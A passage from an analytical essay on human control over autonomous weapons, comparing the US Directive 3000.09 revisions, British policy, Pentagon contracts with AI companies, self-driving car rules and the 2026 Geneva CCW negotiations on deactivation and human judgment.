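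If outdated data did cause the strike, a recent picture of the building or a drone overhead would have given officers a better chance of noticing the mistake. A longer approval time might not have prevented the strike.

### Approval and the definition of an autonomous weapon

Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, reported that the draft text in Geneva concerns systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention. The American directive uses a similar definition. Lavender and Maven would probably fall outside both, because they help find targets but a person approves each one and a separate weapon carries out the attack. A scholarly blog at Utrecht University accordingly calls Lavender a decision-support system.

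The definitions would probably also exclude an FPV drone that follows a tank after losing its link, because the pilot selected the tank. They would cover the Zaporizhzhia drone if the Ukrainian account is correct, because its software selected the final target.

It is reasonable to draw the line at human approval, because a definition that covered every computer program that suggests a target would include a great deal of ordinary military planning. But that line gives legal importance to an approval that may change very little. Suppose officers receive a list of 1,000 names, reject five because they belong to women and approve the rest. If the army removed the officers and connected the list directly to armed drones, it would have an autonomous weapon system by almost any definition, yet 995 of the 1,000 decisions would be the same.

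## What governments already require, and a comparison with self-driving cars

Some governments have written their own rules without waiting for a treaty. The United States issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023. As Lawfare explains, the directive only sets out which weapons need an extra review before development, although many people think it bans some of them. It doesn't apply to mines, cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons, such as Maven.

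### Human judgment over the use of force

The directive's central clause requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version defines "appropriate". The clause covers what the design permits, not what people do in each attack.

Some of this judgment can come before launch. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment in the "envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". The matching clause in the 2012 version did not mention planning. Under the 2023 wording, a commander who chose the valley, the flight time and the target profile could argue that he had exercised appropriate judgment over a munition that nobody could recall.

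The directive says much less about monitoring. The operator's display must provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions, and "transparent feedback on system status", which lets the operator monitor the machine. The directive also calls for monitoring changes in the "operational environment" that could make the weapon fail or require new tests, but this doesn't cover events during an attack, such as a bus turning into a road. No clause expressly requires a person to watch the target area during an attack. However, users must follow the law of war, so any legal duty to watch still applies to them.

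### Finish, stop or ask

A weapon must complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input" before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only time and required the weapon to "seek" input.

The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters when the radio link fails. In Hepworth and colleagues' story, the uncrewed ambulance asked for guidance, received none, and took its detour anyway. Read literally, the 2012 wording would let a weapon continue its attack after a similar unanswered request, but the 2023 wording would not.

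Neither version helps if the danger appears within the limits on time and area. The school bus arrived in the search area at minute 12 of a 30-minute mission, so the munition was not required to stop or ask the operator. The 2023 version requires reviewers to check that a weapon's targeting logic and intended use account for risks to "non-targets". That might lead them to reject a munition that cannot tell a bus from a lorry, or to keep it away from roads, but they make this check before anyone builds the weapon.

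### An easier path for supervised weapons

The directive deals with overriding mainly in its definition of an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon. Operators of such a weapon must be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed. The definition allows some damage, but it comes close to requiring an effective override because it sets a deadline for intervening.

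But autonomous weapons do not have to belong to this class. Most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons can skip this review if they fire only at objects, not people, and defend a base or a crewed vehicle against very fast or very numerous attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow a similar exception for guns such as Phalanx. The 2023 version extended the exemption to weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This weakens the case for the exemption, because a drone ship has no crew who could die while a person decides whether to fire.

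Semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, also skip the review. Selecting a particular formation of tanks counts, but selecting a type of tank is too general. A munition sent to find any tank in the valley is autonomous, while a drone that follows one tank after losing its pilot's signal is semi-autonomous. Gubrud (2015) objected that this category let developers proceed without certification even on weapons intended to kill people. The classification can also depend on instructions to the crew. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that armed forces field some weapons capable of full autonomy as semi-autonomous because their doctrine calls for using them that way.

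ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reported that the core of the directive had not changed. This is fair, but several details that bear on overriding did change:

| Point | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to them | Stop, or "seek" operator input | Stop, or "obtain" operator input |
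| Supervised defences exempt from review | For crewed sites and vehicles | Also for uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses its link | Must not choose new targets | No separate rule |
| Who can request a waiver | Three officials, named together | Any one of four officials |

A drone meant to choose new targets when jammed would now count as autonomous and need senior approval, so the absence of the old rule on lost communication links matters less than it seems. But the old rule was clearer for designers because it prohibited specific behavior, while the 2023 definition depends on what they intend the weapon to do.

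### What operators still do not know

Firlej and Taeihagh studied the 2012 version and other public American documents up to 2018. They matched control by design to the requirement that a weapon allow appropriate human judgment, and the "finger on the button" to the requirement that it finish, stop or ask. They found no specific guidance on when an operator should use the button, but noted that rules of engagement are often classified and may contain more.

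The 2023 version fills only part of this gap. A weapon's display must now make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will, and training must still cover the system's limits and what an enemy might do to it. An operator who has learned all this knows how to stop the weapon but may not know what should make her stop it, just as the Patriot crew who fired on the Tornado did not.

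Firlej and Taeihagh also worried about testing, because nobody can exhaustively test software that keeps learning. The 2023 version adds data collection after a weapon enters service and a test of whether engineers can quickly reprogram its software. It also lowers the standard for tests and training, which in 2012 were supposed to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected and now have to provide "sufficient confidence" that it does.

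The directive allows a waiver for urgent military need, which it does not define. Firlej and Taeihagh concluded that the waiver could remove both the testing requirements and the requirement for human control, leaving only the legal review as binding. This seems too strong, because the 2012 waiver applied to what senior officials had to check before approving a weapon, and most of those requirements also appeared in parts of the directive that the waiver did not cover. The 2023 version has the same structure. Its waiver covers the senior review, but not the testing rules, the separate duty to conduct a legal review, or the rule to finish, stop or ask.

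A waiver removes the check by officials outside the service that wants the weapon. A service in a hurry would then judge for itself whether its operators could stop the weapon in time.

Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are, because there is no public example of what reviewers accepted or rejected as an appropriate level of judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report to Congress which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. A Pentagon spokesperson later said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

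### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says little about what the new text should say on human judgment. It calls for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and correct it when necessary. But the outcome of a strike is visible only after the explosion, so an operator who could see nothing else would be too late to prevent the first mistake, though they could still prevent the next one.

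US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week later about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The update was still pending in late July, according to Tan.

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed something more specific in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but add requirements to it. The systems it covers would have to:

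- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an operation
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of how they selected targets

Under the directive, an override mainly helps a weapon qualify for exemption from the senior review. The bill would make an override a general requirement. However, "adequate" monitoring data is nearly as vague a standard as "appropriate" judgment, and the data may not include a view of the target area. The bill would also create a central record of failures and near misses. If crews reported the mistaken attacks they stopped, the record could provide a count of them, which is missing from the history of Patriot and other air defences. The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon, and as of July it was uncertain whether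 Congress would pass the Senate's rules.

### Britain and the Political Declaration

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits in advance. A weapon could therefore satisfy the policy with nobody watching its target or able to recall it, as long as people had set suitable limits. This is close to Wood's view that control lies in the rules people set before launch.

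JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on "dependable" AI, turns the policy's principles into duties for the people who develop and use military AI. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. This helps with accountability, but an officer who approved a system months earlier cannot intervene in an attack.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, has support from more than 50 countries but does not bind them. Its clause on unintended behavior comes almost word for word from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 directive also contains. Under the clause as first published, states should build in the ability "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A revision in November 2023 weakened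 the clause by making deactivation only one example of how states might respond.

Even the original clause would not have saved the bus, because it requires an off switch only for faults in the machine. A heat-seeking munition that dives at a warm vehicle is working as designed, and the unexpected event is in its surroundings. An operator could use the same switch in both situations. The declaration is broader than the American directive in another way, because it also covers decision-support software. It asks states to train the people who use military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias.

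### Terms in contracts with AI companies

In 2026 human oversight also became an issue in contracts between the Pentagon and AI companies. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to make suppliers accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. In response, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.

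OpenAI reached an agreement at about the same time and published some of its terms. Its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". But the main Pentagon policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to allow for human judgment and never uses the phrase "human control". The Pentagon could argue that the restriction does not apply to a weapon that has passed the senior review. OpenAI also said it had a technical safeguard, which was to run its models only in the cloud and not on the weapons themselves. That makes it harder to use them to steer a drone that has lost its link, but does not prevent the Pentagon from using them to draw up a list of targets.

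Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, connects the June memorandum to this dispute. The memorandum directs agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable a military AI system, block its use or change it significantly without the government's approval. This removes the supplier's possible override. A reasonable argument for doing so is that a company executive is outside the chain of command and does not know what is happening in the target area. But it makes the operator's own override more important, and the memorandum sets no standard for how good that override has to be.

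### Who watches the road

Rules for automated driving are more explicit about whether the person or the machine must monitor the surroundings. The standards body SAE International ranks cars from Level 0, with no automation, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Monitoring shifts from the driver to the car between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in without a prompt. A Level 3 car monitors the road itself in the conditions it was designed for, such as slow motorway traffic. The driver can look away, but must take over when the car alerts them. A Level 4 car brings itself to a safe state if nobody responds.

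Weapons have rough equivalents of these three levels:

| SAE level | Who watches the road | Who handles a problem | Similar weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Driver | Driver, without being asked | Fires automatically while a person supervises |
| 3 | Car | Driver, when the car asks | Asks for operator input when it reaches its limits |
| 4 | Car | Car | Ends its own engagement when it reaches its limits |

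The American directive's rule to stop or ask therefore gives designers a choice between something like Level 4 and something like Level 3.

Firlej and Taeihagh compared autonomous weapons with self-driving cars because the US government seemed to treat them in opposite ways. The Pentagon insisted on human judgment, while the Department of Transportation announced in 2018 that its rules would no longer assume a human driver. The department saw safety drivers mainly as a backup during road tests. Firlej and Taeihagh found it still unclear when people should take back control from a car, or how the car should prompt them.

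Since 2017, German law has required the driver of a highly automated car to take over without delay when the system prompts them, or when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. Under a UN regulation on automated lane keeping, if the driver does not respond to a prompt, the car generally waits at least ten seconds after issuing it and then brings itself to a stop.

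Ten seconds is not enough time for every driver to take over. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked drivers in a simulator to take over with no emergency, they took between about two and 26 seconds. In ten seconds, a car travelling at 130 kilometres an hour covers about 360 metres, while the missile flying towards the warship at 700 metres per second would cover seven kilometres.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows that telling someone to watch does not ensure that they do. An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. American investigators named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause,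 but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had made the driver responsible for a long and mostly uneventful watch, much like Mackworth's clock test.

### What weapons rules could borrow

The German rule would be fairly easy to adapt to weapons. An operator would have to stop a weapon when it signalled a need for help, or when the conditions under which the commander had authorised it obviously no longer held. If the commander had authorised a munition for a road without civilian traffic, the operator would have to abort when a bus arrived. This would give operators the guidance that Firlej and Taeihagh could not find. But to notice such changes, an operator would need a live view of the road, as a driver has through a windscreen.

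Armed forces could also borrow a rule from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Once the Act's rules apply, the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car will generally be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, until she has had time to respond to a request to take over. A similar rule for weapons would address Crootof's concern about scapegoats by protecting operators from blame for strikes they had no realistic chance of stopping. The British law makes a company responsible for the car's driving instead. For a weapon, the natural choice would be the commander who launched it.

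The biggest difference is that a car can usually stop. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, but normally less so than driving on with a failed system. But a warship that holds its fire against a real missile may lose its crew. The 2023 directive allows for this by stating that reducing failures does not mean minimising risk "by never engaging targets".

This difference is much smaller for weapons that attack than for weapons that defend. A loitering munition can keep circling, destroy itself or crash into an empty field, as the American weapon did in Syria in 2015. The mission fails, and troops who were counting on the strike may suffer, but the munition itself harms nobody. Requiring a loitering munition to break off when it loses contact is therefore more reasonable than requiring the same of a ship's gun.

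Any such rule has greater drawbacks in war because an enemy can exploit it. Other road users rarely try to make a car hand control back to its driver, but an enemy gains from jamming a munition that breaks off its attack when it loses its link to its operator. If the munition referred every uncertain case to its operator, the enemy could put out decoys until she had more requests than she could answer. The directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries" for this reason, but such tests can include only the tricks the testers think of.

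Car makers also have more evidence to learn from than weapons developers do. Since 2021, American regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and much of this information is public. The Pentagon does not disclose which weapons it has reviewed. Roads and traffic also change less from day to day than battlefields do, so a fault that appears in one city can be fixed before it causes deaths in another.

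## What the Geneva negotiations have agreed on human control

Weapons have no international equivalent of the UN regulation on automated lane keeping in cars, and the Geneva talks are the main attempt to write one. A Group of Governmental Experts, open to all 128 parties to the CCW, does most of the negotiating and can adopt a text only by consensus. In September 2026 the group adopted its most detailed text so far, which requires control and human judgment over autonomous weapons. The draft it developed from had no clause on monitoring the target area, but it did have one on stopping a weapon, which a timer alone could satisfy.

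### From termination to advance limits

In 2018 China gave the group a position paper that described lethal autonomous weapons by five characteristics: they are lethal, no human intervenes at any stage of the task, nobody can terminate them once they have started, they kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China called weapons with these characteristics unacceptable. It said acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time.

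This makes the override test central, but if a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, hardly any existing weapon qualifies. Nobody can stop a sensor-fused artillery round after launch, for example, but the round does not learn. A weapon whose operator had two seconds to veto a strike would not qualify either, because the operator could technically terminate it. The standard for acceptable weapons is much stricter, since no command can stop a strike in the last moments before impact. Most autonomous weapons in service would therefore belong to neither category.

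The group itself took a looser approach. UN (2018), the report on that year's meetings, described human involvement across a weapon's whole life, from political direction before development to "use and abort" and a review afterwards. The eleven guiding principles of 2019 kept humans responsible for decisions to use weapons, but allowed human-machine interaction to take various forms at various stages.

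By 2023 the experts had agreed on some practical measures. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises their report as saying that states should limit the types of targets, the duration and the geographical scope of an operation, and train the operators. People can do all of this before launch. The measures did not include a means of stopping the weapon.

### Five measures in the December 2025 draft

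In 2023 the CCW's members told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be legally binding. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the work and revised a draft, known as the "rolling text", after each round of talks. The group met formally for 30 days over three years.

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) to include weapons whose target parameters a person has set. The definition therefore covers the loitering munition over the valley, even though staff loaded its target profile.

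The draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Brazil defended this phrase in 2025 on the ground that the control people need varies with the weapon, its surroundings and its mission, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by a disarmament group. Brazil also said that states still had to turn the phrase into practice. The draft attempts this with five measures:

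- Command: the weapon operates under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Effects: those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements.
- Mission parameters: the weapon cannot significantly change these without human intervention.
- Deactivation: people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
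- Perimeter: the weapon operates only within a defined perimeter and against "military objects".

The measure on command does not specify when the human makes the legal assessment. So a commander who studied the valley only before launch could meet the measure, as could the planners of Ekelhof's F-16 mission.

The limits on effects don't specify numbers, so a two-minute mission and a nine-hour mission both count as limited in duration. In the earlier traffic model, with one civilian vehicle an hour, the chance that at least one arrives is 3% during the shorter mission and more than 99.9% during the longer one. The limit on engagements, unlike the others, does nothing to prevent the first mistake, but it can prevent repeats. If software mistakes school buses for lorries, a weapon limited to one strike can hit only one of them.

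Hepworth and colleagues' uncrewed ambulance took a detour that exceeded its limit by two percentage points, which shows the difficulty with mission parameters. Whether an armed vehicle could do the same depends on whether that excess counts as significant. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports criticism in January of the word "significantly", and complaints that the draft did not require weapons to be predictable, reliable or traceable.

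All five are measures that states "should" take, "inter alia", so even a strict reader would struggle to treat them as firm obligations.

### When a timer is enough

The words "and/or" let a state choose between human deactivation and an automatic mechanism. In the school bus example, the munition dives at minute 14 of a 30-minute mission. If a timer would destroy it at minute 30, it satisfies the deactivation measure even though nobody could have called off the strike. The German SMArt 155 round would also pass, because its submunitions destroy themselves if they find no target.

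Human deactivation would not necessarily protect the bus either. The draft does not define "timely", require the operator to know what the weapon is about to hit, or address a lost radio link. A drone might still meet the requirement if its pilot can deactivate it only until a jammer cuts the link on the final approach.

An automatic mechanism can disable a weapon that its operator can no longer reach, which could otherwise remain dangerous for years, as landmines do. Requiring human deactivation for every weapon would also prohibit rounds that, like ordinary shells, land soon after firing. A better clause would require human deactivation wherever the flight is long enough for it to be useful, as with a munition that circles for two hours, and include a timer as a backup. The ICRC takes roughly this position when it asks for human intervention as far as feasible.

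### Nobody has to watch the target area

None of the five measures requires anyone to watch the target area. Elsewhere the draft calls for understandable interfaces, trained operators and steps against automation bias. These would help an operator who could already see the road. But an understandable interface can still show nothing of the road, which would leave its user in much the same position as Kakko's person in a box.

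The measure on effects is the closest to a monitoring test, because controlling a weapon's effects may sometimes require a live view. The draft also repeats that users must take precautions in attack, so any existing legal duty to watch remains. However, its examples of how to control effects are all limits that people can set in advance, which puts the draft closer to Wood's position than to Sharkey's on this point.

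The prohibition may protect the bus better than the measures do. Like existing law, it would probably rule out launching the munition, whatever its timer, over a road civilians regularly use. But on a road that is usually empty, only someone watching would notice the bus.

### Does control have to last?

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript of one afternoon, shows how governments disagreed about human control.

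In den Bosch had suggested replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only the judgment. Israel supported the change because some readers might take the old phrase to mean ongoing human control. It argued that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it, without continuous supervision. Britain also preferred the new order, since it considers human mechanisms only one part of the controls that may be needed for a weapon to comply with the law.

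Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently human. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the same session, Bonnie Docherty urged states to link the word "human" to both judgment and control. Greece could accept either order because it thought the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercise control.

The order of the words affects whether a timer is a form of control in its own right. It is one if control does not have to be human, but otherwise it only carries out a decision that somebody made earlier.

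Another proposal, apparently from Ireland, would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". This is close to an override test, because a person who judges that an attack should stop can give effect to that judgment only if she can stop it. Singapore objected that the wording seemed to imply constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats can arrive within seconds.

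Singapore's example is strong for a ship's gun but much weaker for a loitering munition, whose operator could keep the ability to stop it for nearly all of a two-hour flight. The proposal would also have required only a capacity, not its constant use. An exception for defensive weapons, like the one Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest, would have addressed Singapore's example while keeping the requirement for weapons that search for targets.

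Even the ICRC did not ask for constant control. It agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but said that people must control the weapon's effects in each attack. A small search area and a short flight can provide some of that control, so this position does not rule out weapons that nobody can recall.

The ICRC wanted states to treat all of the measures as required, and pointed out that they were already undemanding. They set no maximum area or duration, and two of them required only that users "can" do something. Canada disagreed, saying that the measures should depend on context and were not existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh feared that expressions such as "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options.

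This dispute probably matters more than the order of the words. If the measures are cumulative, an autonomous weapon needs both limits on its mission and a way to be deactivated, but if states may choose among them, a government could restrict the targets and leave out deactivation.

### What changed before the report was adopted

References to the control measures are easy to confuse because the measures' paragraph number kept changing. The adopted report followed a draft of 7 July and a revision of 3 September, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

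| Text | Where the control measures stood |
|---|---|
| Draft of 18 December 2025 | Part III, paragraph 7 |
| Draft report of 7 July 2026 | Paragraph 36 |
| Chair's suggestions, discussed at the last session | Paragraph 38 |
| Revised draft of 3 September | Paragraph 37 |
| Text of 4 September, hours before adoption | Paragraph 36 |

By July the draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC asked states to restore this restriction and to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In den Bosch's later suggestions also dropped the limit on the number of engagements, on the view that a limit on the scale of the operation made it redundant. The ICRC disagreed, and Portugal, Ireland and Egypt joined it in asking for the limit on engagements to be restored.

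On 3 September, In den Bosch removed a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that users could not operate lawfully. According to a UN transcript of that day, he removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Austria, Brazil, New Zealand and others regretted the removal. Norway called the remaining compromise a "razor-thin landing zone", according to the UN transcript of the afternoon.

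In December the text did not require weapons to be predictable, but the July draft required an autonomous weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. On 3 September Chile complained that explainability no longer had the same status as the other three. Human Rights Watch says the adopted report contains none of the four, and blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text.

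This loss matters most for weapons that nobody can watch or stop. Their users depend entirely on limits set in advance, and can choose sensible limits only if they can predict what the weapon will do within them. An operator with a camera and an abort command has another chance to stop the weapon if the prediction is wrong.

The remaining requirement is weaker. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, records in den Bosch telling delegates that the use and anticipated effects of autonomous weapons in different circumstances must be ones that "can be understood". He had introduced similar wording on 3 September because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. An operator could therefore receive a weapon that experts can understand but she does not.

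Human Rights Watch also reports that the final version cut references to ethical considerations and to design and development. The second cut matters for overriding because engineers decide during development whether a munition will have a data link and an abort command. A commander who receives a munition without these features cannot add them before an attack.

The deactivation clause probably remains in some form. Docherty had named the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon as something states should keep, and Human Rights Watch does not list it among the cuts.

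### Which weapons the report covers

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report defines lethal autonomous weapon systems by what they can do. The new wording, quoted in Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), covers weapons and technological components that operate together and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

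Before the report was adopted, in den Bosch put on record how the group had understood this. According to the UN transcript, whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on its capability, not on its primary function or the purpose of its design. In American practice, by contrast, doctrine can make a weapon capable of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous. Under the Geneva understanding, such a weapon would count as autonomous, so its users could not avoid the control measures just by promising that a person would select the targets.

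In den Bosch also distinguished a category of targets from a specific group of targets that the people planning or carrying out an attack have identified. The definition includes a weapon that chooses its own targets within a category, but may exclude one sent against such a group. The American directive makes much the same distinction.

Sari thinks the words "operating together" may cover more than states intended. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, as a launcher and its missile are. The new wording could include a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, another system confirms it and a third attacks. Equipment might then need a legal review as part of a weapon merely because it could contribute to such an attack. If Sari is right, the definition could cover software such as Maven if it can feed targets to an autonomous weapon, even though a person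 approves each strike today. In den Bosch maintained that the old and new phrases meant the same thing.

### What governments say they accepted

The group adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, but it is officially dated 4 September because in den Bosch had followed the diplomatic custom of stopping the clock. A few hours earlier, Türkiye had stated the terms on which it would join the consensus. In its view, references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. It also said that the paragraph on mission parameters does not prevent a weapon from acting by itself within limits a person has authorised.

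Türkiye's statement does not bind anyone else, but the text gives little basis for rejecting it. Neither Israel nor Singapore accepted continuous control, and the ICRC had not asked for it. It is harder to settle whether a weapon that flies for two hours may lack any means of human intervention. A state could reject continuous control and still require some means of intervention in such a weapon.

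Russia accepts the principle of human control but rejects an international standard for it. At the preparatory meeting it called human control important for complying with the law, but said states should decide its specific forms and methods. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Russia could therefore endorse the report and still treat programming before launch as sufficient control, as the third of Crootof's three imaginary states does.

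The United States has also opposed new binding rules. During the September session it proposed narrower wording on which law applies to autonomous weapons, and Britain and Canada supported the proposal. Human Rights Watch says the report now refers only to IHL, whereas In den Bosch described its standard as international law applicable in armed conflict. The difference could matter if a government used such weapons for policing, where human rights law allows lethal force much less often.

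Austria thought the result fell well short of what it wanted, but said it provided a solid basis for a treaty. It warned that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". Britain and China wanted a new mandate that all parties could accept. This is more cautious because any party can withhold its agreement.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of a campaign against autonomous weapons, reports in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) that Brazil spoke in September 2025 for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to call on the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" (*Lethal autonomous weapons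 systems*, 2025). After the September 2026 session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members.

Those 70 were a majority of about 55%, but the conference needed consensus. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. On 18 November the ICRC urged states to act while they could still preserve meaningful human control. The talks ended on 21 November after an all-night session. The conference settled for asking states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

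Press accounts agree that the conference left the legal force of any future instrument open, but they differ slightly on who was responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that talks will continue until 2028. Both JURIST and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also name the United States as an opponent.

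The new mandate is still a small advance if the reported wording is accurate. In 2023 the experts had to formulate elements of an instrument, and now they are to work on the instrument itself. They could require human deactivation for long flights or add a measure on watching the target area. But Russia, the United States or any other member could block either change or prevent the final text from becoming binding.

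States that want more could negotiate outside the CCW, as they did in the 1990s when they banned landmines triggered by people. Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing autonomous weapons in another forum would be counterproductive. A separate treaty could include a strict override clause without Russian or American consent. However, neither country joined the landmine ban, and a treaty without them would leave out two of the armed forces whose autonomous weapons most need to be covered.
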